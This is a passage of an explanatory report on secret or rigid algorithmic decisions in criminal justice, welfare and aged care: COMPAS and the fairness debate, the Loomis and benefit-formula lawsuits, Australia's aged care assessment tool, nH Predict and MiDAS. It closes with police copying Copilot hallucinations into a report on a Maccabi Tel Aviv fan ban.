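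Errors also happen in simple, published scoring systems. In California, somebody mistyped a defendant's criminal history into one, and the court released him before trial. He then killed a bystander. Still, a form with a few lines is easier to check than one with 137. According to Rudin and colleagues, officials in Broward County sometimes misused COMPAS by basing decisions about release before trial on the score meant for parole.

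### ProPublica's figures and the company's reply

The best-known argument about COMPAS is over race. In 2016, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica collected the scores of Broward County defendants whom police had arrested in 2013 or 2014, and looked up whether they were arrested again by the end of March 2016, as *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) describes. It published its method in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). The newsroom's counts for Black and white defendants give these rates, where "higher score" means 5 or more:

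| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher score, among those not arrested again | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low score, among those arrested again | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Arrested again, among those with a higher score | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

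ProPublica relied on the second and third rows. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely to have had a low score. The company, equivant, relied on the last row. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge of bias and argues for what it calls predictive parity, meaning that a higher score indicates about the same risk whatever the person's race.

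Both readings of the table are right. Amsterdam ran into the same conflict when it tried to build a fair welfare model, and a short piece of algebra explains it. Let *p* be the share of a group who are arrested again, *S* the sensitivity and *V* the positive predictive value. The true flags make up *p* × *S* of the group. For every true flag there are (1 − *V*)/*V* false ones, and the false ones all fall on the 1 − *p* who are not arrested again. The false alarm rate among those people is therefore

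*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*)/*V* × *S*.

Suppose *V* and *S* are both 60% in two groups, and half of the first group and 40% of the second are arrested again. The false alarm rate is 1 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 40% in the first group and 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 27% in the second. A developer can make the two rates equal only by letting *V* or *S* differ between the groups, unless the groups have equal rearrest rates or the model never raises a false alarm. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, and a separate team led by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg each published a proof of this kind in 2016.

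The proof doesn't establish which standard a court should prefer. *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*, a teaching case, treats the choice as political and moral, which seems right. A judge who reads "high risk" on a report needs the score to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who would never have offended again has more reason to care about the false alarm rate. The 51% and 39% are rates of new arrests, a proxy for crime that depends on where police patrol, so neither side could measure bias in predicting actual crime.

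The first and last rows also contain a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found that the journalists had applied the two-year limit only to people who were not arrested again, so the data set included too many people who were. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45% to 36%, but hardly changes the error rates in the middle rows.

### Whether the score depends on race

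ProPublica made a second claim, which doesn't follow from the table. It fitted a regression to the scores and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a higher score after adjusting for age, sex, past crimes and new arrests. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a reply by criminologists, called the statistics faulty. ProPublica stood by the finding in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* and defended the adjustment as necessary for a fair comparison.

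Rudin and her co-authors object that the regression assumed each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount. If that is false, race can seem to matter when it doesn't. Suppose a formula uses only age, and gives 8 points at 20, 4 at 40 and 3 at 60. The best straight line through those points gives 7.5, 5 and 2.5, so it is half a point too low for the 20-year-olds and a point too high for the 40-year-olds. If more of the Black defendants are 20 and more of the white defendants are 40, part of this error will appear as an effect of race in a regression that includes race. Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average.

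To find out how COMPAS treats age, the researchers plotted scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which usually belonged to someone with no earlier record. These lowest scores formed a bent line, although the company's guide implied a straight one. Each additional year of age lowered the raw general score by 0.056 up to about age 33, but by only 0.021 after 50. The company later called the equation in its guide an informal description and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope, which comes close to confirming the finding.

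After subtracting the effect of age, the researchers tried to predict the rest of the general score with and without race. In their most accurate model, the typical error was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it, so race added very little. But they had none of the 22 questions on work, education and drug use, which could be the part of COMPAS that correlates with race. They hypothesize that the score depends on race weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are known. They suggested at first that criminal history hardly mattered, but found a clearer link when they counted arrests instead of charges, as the company said it did.

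This objection doesn't change the unequal error rates. Rudin and her co-authors respond that a rule based on age alone would be as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. That makes it less likely that the formula uses race, but it doesn't settle whether a court should count a defendant's youth against him when doing so leads to more false alarms for Black defendants.

Secrecy made the dispute longer and vaguer than necessary. Several teams spent years trying to infer from the outside how the score worked, which the company could have shown by publishing a page of weights. ProPublica had released its own data and code, which let other people find its mistakes.

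### Three rules that do as well

On the Broward data, a computer search for the best short list of rules produced this model, which Rudin prints in full:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
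4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The model's rates of true and false alarms were similar to those of COMPAS. It uses only three facts, so a clerk has few chances to make an error, and a defendant could check his own result in a few seconds.

The developer of COMPAS, equivant, has contested results like this one. When a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a rule based on two questions predicted about as well as COMPAS, equivant replied that testing a rule on the same sample that produced it makes the rule look better than it is. That is a reasonable worry about any single study, but Rudin's paper with Wang and Coker cites similar results from several data sets. equivant also argued that the equal accuracy counted in its favour, because it showed that COMPAS had reached an AUROC of 0.70, the accepted standard in the field. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* disputes their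 other claim, that lay people predict as well as COMPAS does.

Matching COMPAS is a low standard, though, since by ProPublica's counts it predicted correctly for 65% of Black and white defendants. Rudin and her co-authors do not recommend that courts adopt the three rules. They argue that anyone can see what the rules do and criticise them, for example for treating young men more harshly than young women.

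### Eric Loomis's sentence

Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's permission. COMPAS ranked him as high risk, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis suspected that COMPAS had treated him more harshly because of his sex. According to Chan (2024), he also argued that it was not designed for sentencing. Northpointe's own field guide describes COMPAS as a tool to support decisions about placing offenders in the community, used together with professional judgement.

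Loomis could see the answers on his form. But the court refused to let him see how COMPAS weighed them, as CDT's *Trade Secrets and Algorithms as Barriers to Social Justice* (2017) recounts, so he could not find out what his sex had added to the score. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that a judge was free to disregard the score. But it required a written warning in every pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score. Among other things, the warning must tell the judge that the company has claimed trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

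It is hard to see how a judge can properly weigh advice without knowing its basis. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett pointed out that the judge understood the calculation no better than the defence did. COMPAS, for example, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so a man in Broward County who was charged with kidnapping but had no earlier record received a score of 1. Judges are supposed to take the seriousness into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

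The judge had the score at sentencing but later said he would have given the same sentence without it. Nobody could establish whether the score was wrong, so the case can't be used as evidence for or against its accuracy.

People scored by COMPAS do not have full access to its variables and scoring, although the company says every agency using it does. Wexler argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that trade secrets should have no special privilege in criminal cases. Instead of requiring publication, courts can issue a protective order, which lets a defendant's experts inspect a secret but makes them liable to punishment if they leak it. The makers of STRmix, a program that interprets DNA samples, offer defendants its source code on such terms and claimed 54% of the American market in 2017, so disclosure does not seem to have ruined their business. When a federal judge ordered New York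 City's medical examiner to hand over the code of a similar program, expert witnesses soon found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

### What other lawsuits brought out

People have had more success challenging secret calculations about jobs, care and benefits. The systems behind these calculations had little in common technically, and only some learned from data.

| System | What it calculated | How people built it |
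|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk of a new crime | Experts chose the factors; the company describes a logistic regression |
| Houston's teacher scores | A teacher's effect on pupils' test results | Statistical model fitted to test scores |
| Idaho's care budgets | Yearly budget for a disabled adult | Formula with weights fitted to past cases |
| Arkansas's care hours | Weekly hours of help at home | Fixed sorting rules |
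| SyRI, in the Netherlands | Who might be committing fraud | Undisclosed |

Houston's school district bought scores from the software company SAS and used them to evaluate teachers and sometimes to dismiss them. The company kept its software secret, and an expert hired by the teachers could not reproduce the scores. In May 2017, a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He also noted that the scores depended on one another, so an error in one teacher's score could alter everybody else's. No court found that a particular score was wrong, but the district settled that autumn and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

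The Houston teachers' legal challenge got further than Loomis's, even though he stood to lose his liberty and they stood to lose their jobs. This was partly because the district could dismiss a teacher largely because of the score, while the Wisconsin court treated COMPAS as one piece of advice among several. An agency that wants to keep a formula secret therefore has a legal reason to call it advisory, however staff use it in practice.

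Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The formula was a simple learned model, a regression in a spreadsheet. When many budgets fell, officials refused to explain the calculation and called it a trade secret. A court ordered them to disclose it. The state had discarded a large share of its past records because they were incomplete or clearly wrong, and had fitted the formula to the rest. Anyone with the records could have found this fault. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable to use and that the state had violated people's right to due process.

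In 2016 Arkansas replaced its nurses' judgement about home care with sorting rules, and many severely disabled people lost hours of help. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and others. The lawsuit revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which had changed the hours of hundreds of people, usually by reducing them. The state's supreme court upheld an order against the cuts in 2017, and a judge struck down the rules the next year because the state had not given the public proper notice of them. The rules made no predictions, so this case, like Robodebt, does not involve black-box prediction. But the secrecy worked as it did with COMPAS. People could see that their hours had fallen but could not trace the fall to a coding error.

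The Idaho and Arkansas cases reach the fourth evidence grade because courts found a violation of rights in Idaho and a threat of serious harm in Arkansas. In both cases, disclosure exposed mistakes that were easy to understand.

In the SyRI case, by contrast, the court never saw how the system worked. The Dutch government used SyRI, which was separate from the model in the childcare scandal, to combine records from several agencies and flag people in chosen neighbourhoods for possible fraud. Officials kept the risk indicators secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to them, and did not notify the people it flagged. The government said that the system did not learn by itself, but the District Court of The Hague could not verify this. In February 2020, the court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could check the system. The government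 did not appeal. The court did not decide whether SyRI was effective at finding fraud.

### Legal rights to an explanation

People in the European Union now have a fairly strong right to learn how an automated decision was made. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and entitles people to information about the logic involved. When Rudin wrote about the regulation in 2018, it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate.

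The EU Court of Justice settled much of this on 27 February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not use it. One acceptable explanation is to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which Rodríguez had to work out from other prisoners' forms. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much to pass on.

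The ruling is in force, but it applies only to automated decisions, and an agency can argue that a member of staff made the real one. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held in 2023 that a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Criminal courts and police come under a separate EU law, so a European defendant in Loomis's position could not simply rely on the credit cases.

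The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that seriously affects a person, even if an official made the decision. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment of July 2026 postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for others to August 2028. Because the right applies only to high-risk systems, it may be of little use to people before those dates. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It would probably not have covered Arkansas's sorting rules, although the people harmed by them needed an explanation just as much.

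Australia has no comparable law yet. On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on automated decisions by federal agencies. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess the risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and, with some exceptions, leave discretionary judgements to people. The bill would give people a right to ask for a review. The House of Representatives was still considering it when the Vietnamese news site Tin Tức reported on it later in the year in *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026).

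According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, Australia's Attorney-General is to develop a framework for automated decisions, following a recommendation of the Robodebt Royal Commission. Public consultation ended in January 2025, and Tin Tức reports that a draft still has no date. Meanwhile, the government has proposed a disability insurance law that would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which normally call for human judgement. In a post quoted by iTnews, former human rights commissioner Ed Santow said the law would make such decisions harder to review.

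## Care and benefit decisions that staff could not easily overrule

Older Australians who need help at home already face the kind of decision the proposed disability law would allow. Since 1 November 2025, software has set their home care funding and their priority in the queue, and the trained assessor who interviews them cannot change either. Human checks on two American systems failed in other ways.

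| System | Who could have stopped a wrong result | What happened to that check |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Assessment Tool, Australia | The assessor, on seeing the result | New rules removed the power in November 2025 |
| nH Predict, United States | The insurer's staff, before payment for a patient's rehabilitation ended | Managers reportedly set targets that discouraged it |
| MiDAS, Michigan | An agency employee, before a finding of fraud | The agency automated many findings from 2013 to 2015 |

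### From an interview to a funding level

Under Australia's Support at Home programme, an assessor interviews the older person and fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital form that combines 11 questionnaires on physical, mental and social needs. One algorithm then converts the answers into one of eight funding levels, and another assigns a priority category. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* puts annual funding at A$10,731 for the lowest level and A$78,106 for the highest. An error of one level can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

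The article argues that the best way to build such a tool is to assess many people, find out what care they need, then check whether the care they received produced good results. There is no public evidence that the government did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with each set of answers would need, and their scores shaped the rules.

An invented example shows how much depends on those scores. Suppose a rule rates memory problems and walking problems from 0 to 10, multiplies each rating by a weight, adds the results, and gives the higher of two funding levels to anyone with at least 30 points. Joan has severe dementia but walks well, while Peter has a fairly good memory but can barely walk.

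| | Memory problems | Walking problems | Points if the weights are 3 and 3 | Points if the weights are 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 8 | 1 | 27 | 34 |
| Peter | 2 | 8 | 30 | 24 |

With the first weights only Peter gets the higher level, and with the second only Joan does. Even if an assessor recorded every answer perfectly, the rule might still underfund one of them. To find out which weights are better, somebody would have to follow people like Joan and Peter and see how much help they needed. The rule uses the experts' estimates as a proxy for need, much as the American care programmes used medical costs. Critics suspect that the real rules underrate dementia, safety risks and complex illness.

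Errors in the 11 questionnaires also add up, as they do on the long COMPAS form. If each questionnaire were right for 95% of people, and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people. Not every error would change the funding level, but nobody has published how often the final level is wrong.

The health department insists that the tool is not artificial intelligence, and *Aged care single assessment system*, from the national audit office (ANAO), also calls it a "rules-based algorithm". That description is fair, because people wrote the rules, but it doesn't make the tool transparent. Like COMPAS, the tool estimates something unknown about a person with a formula that its users could not see until October 2026.

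### How assessors lost the override

Assessors could once accept the tool's results or adjust them, according to a May 2025 government guide cited by HelloCare (2025), an aged care news site. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government had decided to end this in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year before the guide appeared. The change took effect on 1 November 2025, together with a new Aged Care Act.

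Assessors' official instructions therefore described a power they were about to lose. Emails released by the Department of Health and Aged Care (2026) show officials exchanging "Dot points on override" on 14 October, 18 days before the change. HelloCare (2026) reports that there was no public consultation or announcement. Lynda Henderson, a consultant who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the finished system a betrayal of what the group had intended.

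In February 2026, Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Rae said the algorithm did not replace assessors, but workers disputed this in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026). According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), assessors still collect the answers, prepare the support plan and approve some services. But they have to work within the funding and priority that the software has set, even when they consider the result clinically wrong.

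Removing the override also removed a source of evidence about where the department's rules fail. If assessors can depart from a result and must write down why, the department can notice patterns, such as repeated departures for people with dementia. Without that record, it has to rely more on complaints and appeals, which frail people without family are probably the least likely to make.

### What the appeals show

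*Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by the Coalition politician David Batt, says officials told the Senate of 989 requests for review in the first five months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. That is a rise from about 14 a month to about 200. The tool may have made more mistakes than the old system, but the loss of the override could have caused much of the rise by itself, because disagreements that an assessor could once have settled by adjusting the result now require a formal appeal.

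Aged Care Guide, a website for families, gives the outcomes of 541 requests for review. Reviewers ruled on 224 decisions, affirming 92 and changing or setting aside 132 (59%). People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing.

This is not the tool's error rate, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have received a bad result. The figure may also include people whose health had worsened since the interview, or whose assessor had entered a wrong answer. A wrongly entered answer is a different problem from a rule that gives too few points for dementia. Still, with 132 decisions changed, it is hard to justify a system that doesn't let the person closest to the case change any.

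### The Ombudsman's findings

Iain Anderson, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigates complaints about federal agencies. He opened an inquiry into the tool in April 2026 and published a 104-page report on 26 October. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the decision to open the inquiry.

He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the report calls the tool a "technological black box" because public information did not adequately explain how answers became results. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for plain explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind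 automated decisions, and the other for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result. That is a sensible test of openness, because a description of the general method would not let Joan's family find out that one more point for memory would have raised her level.

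The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. Officials had told the Senate that nobody trialled the algorithm before its introduction. Both statements can be true, because trialling the questions does not test whether the final rules give people the right funding. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

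He also said that the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a report in The Guardian, says the department had not checked whether all assessors had the clinical qualifications their work required.

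The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. It recounts a family's complaint that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. SBS News' *'Never seen anything so complicated'* (2026) reports on a man who died after the system had rated him a low priority. Either result may have been wrong, but neither account can show what the correct rating would have been, or that faster help would have prevented the man's death.

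The law makes the software's result the decision, so decisions certainly followed it. The evidence that particular results were wrong is weaker. The 132 changed decisions bring the case to the third evidence grade, with some doubt about how many of them were due to errors in the tool. The case doesn't reach the fourth grade because the Ombudsman established bad administration, but not that a wrong result harmed a particular person.

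### The case for one rule for everyone

The department says that aged care funding is limited and that a standard method shares it consistently and fairly. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the same promise in other Australian programmes, that computers will be more consistent than fallible people. The argument has some merit, because if assessors could raise a funding level, a family that argues well might get more than an equally frail person who lives alone. Amsterdam also tested its welfare caseworkers and found that they had biases too.

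But a fixed rule treats people alike only if assessors record their answers alike, which is hard to guarantee when the department has not checked the assessors' qualifications. An assessor who expects a wrong result might also exaggerate the answers to avoid it. Her judgement would then affect the outcome without leaving a record, whereas an official override would leave one. A rule with the wrong weights is also consistently unfair to everyone like Joan.

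The government has made concessions in stages. In June 2026 it began a rapid review of the tool, and in July it announced a procedure for assessors to refer results they think are wrong to the department. SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026) reports that the procedure did not satisfy critics. On 16 October the government announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027.

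The Ombudsman doubted that the July procedure was enough. One of his ten recommendations was a law letting the officials who make assessment decisions replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department merely "noted" the recommendation and pointed to its narrower procedure for complex cases. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, has introduced a bill to restore the override.

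A Senate committee has also called for an immediate change in the law. Its interim report makes 19 recommendations, according to *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, HeadTopics' summary of an ABC report. Senators argued that the two algorithms often underestimate need. Labor's senators reserved their comments for the final report, and the committee has extended its inquiry until November 2027.

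According to the same summary, more than 6,400 people died while waiting for Support at Home funding, and over 106,000 were still waiting on 30 June. These figures reflect the length of the queue, and it would be wrong to attribute the deaths to the algorithm, though it helps decide who waits longest. One member of parliament said the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. Rae blamed a shortage of capacity among care providers. If he is right, a more generous algorithm would not by itself have produced more care, though greater accuracy could still have changed who got it first.

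### Rehabilitation stays and the nH Predict forecast

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled Americans. After a hospital stay, a plan may pay for rehabilitation in a nursing home until it decides the patient no longer qualifies. The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, developed nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need to stay. The tool compares the patient's age, diagnosis, living situation and physical abilities with the records of about six million earlier patients.

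nH Predict, unlike the Australian tool, is clearly a predictive model built from past cases. Past stays are an imperfect measure of need, because a stay can end when the patient has recovered or when the insurer stops paying. The length of a typical stay is also little help in predicting the needs of a patient who develops an infection in the second week.

Ross and Herman (2023) reported in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, an investigation for the health news site STAT, that naviHealth's managers wanted patients' stays to be within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted, and tightened the target to 1% in 2023. For a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If managers instead applied the target to an employee's average, patients who stayed longer than predicted would have to be offset by others who left early. Staff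 were formally allowed to depart from the forecast, but they risked discipline or dismissal if they strayed from the target.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to what help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. But if the target worked as employees described, the tool's forecast could determine when payment ended, even though it was not formally the coverage decision.

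*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews in those years. The increase is only indirect evidence about nH Predict, because refusing to pay for any rehabilitation is a different decision from ending a stay on a forecast date. UnitedHealth said the report mischaracterised Medicare Advantage and its clinical practices.

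The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In their complaint, they allege that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, because over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. The 90% figure therefore describes a tiny and probably untypical group, so it has the same weakness as the Australian review figures, but to a greater degree. It still suggests that many people who accepted a denial could have won an appeal.

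In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the families pursue claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, partly because the plan documents had said that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The ruling did not decide whether software had made them instead. Employees and internal documents provide fairly strong evidence that managers pressed staff to follow the forecasts. But there is no published measurement of the forecasts' errors, so the case does not securely reach even the second evidence grade.

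### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared what people had reported when claiming unemployment benefit with their employers' records. If the two did not match, the system sent the claimant a short questionnaire. If the claimant did not reply within about ten days, or gave an answer that the system's rules classed as suspicious, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case.

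Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using when they found work. The system also sometimes averaged a person's earnings over a quarter of the year, the same mistake later made in Robodebt with yearly income. In Michigan, people found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

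The agency stopped the fully automatic findings in 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. In 2017 it reported these results:

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 automatic findings. Findings that involved staff were wrong far less often, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. But the agency still had to reverse almost 10,000 findings that involved staff. Involving staff was evidently not much protection if they treated an unexplained mismatch as proof of dishonesty.

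The agency refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's supreme court ruled that people could seek damages from the state for taking their property without due process, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that autumn. The court was deciding whether the claims could proceed, so it did not determine each person's losses. The case reaches the fourth evidence grade because the official review established that the agency had wrongly accused tens of thousands of people.

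MiDAS made its automatic findings by matching records and applying rules about deadlines and answers, not by making predictions. This case therefore belongs with Robodebt and the Arkansas care rules rather than with nH Predict.

### Clear rules without the power to depart from them

A clearer model would have done little for the Australian assessors. If they had seen that the rules gave too few points for dementia, they could have explained this to Joan's family but not raised her funding. Her family would have gained more, because they would have known which answers to dispute and whether an appeal had any chance. Publishing the rules would also let outside researchers run thousands of invented cases through them and look for groups that get odd results.

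An explanation of an nH Predict forecast might help a patient's doctor point out that it did not account for an infection. An employee of the insurer could use the same explanation to justify a longer stay, but would still miss the length-of-stay target. The Michigan system's rules were simple enough for any employee to understand, but for nearly two years it could accuse people without an employee's involvement. Claimants needed a notice that reached them and listed the weeks and earnings in dispute.

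Giving staff back their authority would not be enough either, as the 44% shows. An assessor who can overrule a result but cannot see how the software reached it has to guess whether the software missed the fact that worries her or already counted it. If she raises Joan's level because Joan has dementia, when the rules already gave that full weight, she counts the same need twice and puts someone else in the queue at a disadvantage.

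## False text from language models in official and clinical work

An Australian aged-care assessor knows that software set a person's funding, but an official who reads a false sentence in a police report may not know that software wrote it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, produce ordinary prose, so when someone copies their mistakes into a letter or a medical note, the mistakes look like facts that somebody has checked.

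### How a false sentence arises

A language model is a predictive model whose label is the next word. In training, a computer gives it the start of a passage from a huge collection of text and adjusts its internal numbers to make the word that really came next more probable. To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

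P(*w*₁) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × P(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. None of them measures whether the finished sentence is true.

Suppose somebody asks a language model about a foreign football club's visits to Wales, and the model has written "Its last match in Wales was against". In the training text, words like these are nearly always followed by the name of a Welsh club. The model might give Cardiff City a probability of 45%, Swansea City 30% and Wrexham 15%. If the club has never played in Wales, all three are false. Once the model has added "Cardiff City", it is likely to add a competition and a date, because sentences about matches usually contain them. A true answer would have had to start differently, but few texts start that way because people seldom write about matches that did not happen.

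Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. Copilot and similar products can also search the web and use the pages they find. This helps if the right page exists, but the model still writes the answer one word at a time.

A claim about a football match is easy to look up, unlike a prisoner's risk score. But once someone pastes the claim into a report, readers can't see that it came from a language model, whereas a risk score usually reaches an official with the tool's name attached. The exact date and the name of the competition also give readers less reason to check.

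### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without any away supporters. The city council's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on sports ground safety, had followed advice from West Midlands Police and recommended giving them no tickets. The police later told the group in a report that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place.

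Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, examined the police's evidence and reported to the home secretary. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, listed the match among eight inaccuracies in the police's report. A police interviewee told his inspectors that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had twice told members of parliament that it did not come from AI. In December 2025 he blamed "social media scraping", and on 6 January 2026 he blamed a Google search. He corrected himself in writing six days later.

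The match cannot have caused the original ban, as the order of events shows.

| Date in October 2025 | What police gave the group | Known errors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Spoken briefing | One wrong detail about flag burning |
| 10 | Letter to the group's chair | Exaggerated claims about Maccabi fans in Amsterdam, some from an AI search |
| 16 | Spoken briefing, after which the group advised the ban | None of the letter's errors repeated |
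| 24 | Written report for a fresh look at the decision | The letter's errors, more exaggerations and the West Ham match |

The match could have helped the police defend the ban on 24 October, but probably only slightly, because the sentence Cooke quotes mentions no disorder there.

The false claims about Amsterdam matter more. Maccabi had played Ajax there in November 2024, amid serious violence. The Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that the police's view of these events was the "tipping point" for recommending a ban. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the police's key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. It also found that AI-sourced material was already in the letter of 10 October, six days before the ban.

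According to that letter, "people were thrown into the river" in disorder aimed at Muslim communities. The later report blamed Maccabi fans for throwing people in. But Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, apparently at the hands of a pro-Palestinian group. Because the evidence about the query is confidential, outsiders cannot tell which of the claims came from Copilot, or whether Copilot invented them or repeated an error from a web page.

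Software did not cause all the mistakes. The report said 5,000 Dutch officers were on duty in Amsterdam, a number Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Dutch police said they had mentioned that figure when discussing a different match, in Paris. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the advice. The police had real intelligence that some people in Birmingham meant to "arm themselves" against the visitors, so they might have recommended a ban even without the false claims.

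The case reaches the third evidence grade for the claims about Amsterdam, because the committee found that police relied on false information, some of it AI-generated, to form their view of the fans. Taken alone, the West Ham match reaches only the second grade. The committee also found that the police had damaged their relations with Birmingham's Jewish community, but it did not attribute this to the AI text, so the case does not reach the fourth grade.

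In August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff, and the investigation is still open. The office alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It also said in the announcement that the 24 October report "underpinned" the ban, which fits Cooke's dates only if "the ban" means the decision to keep the ban in place.

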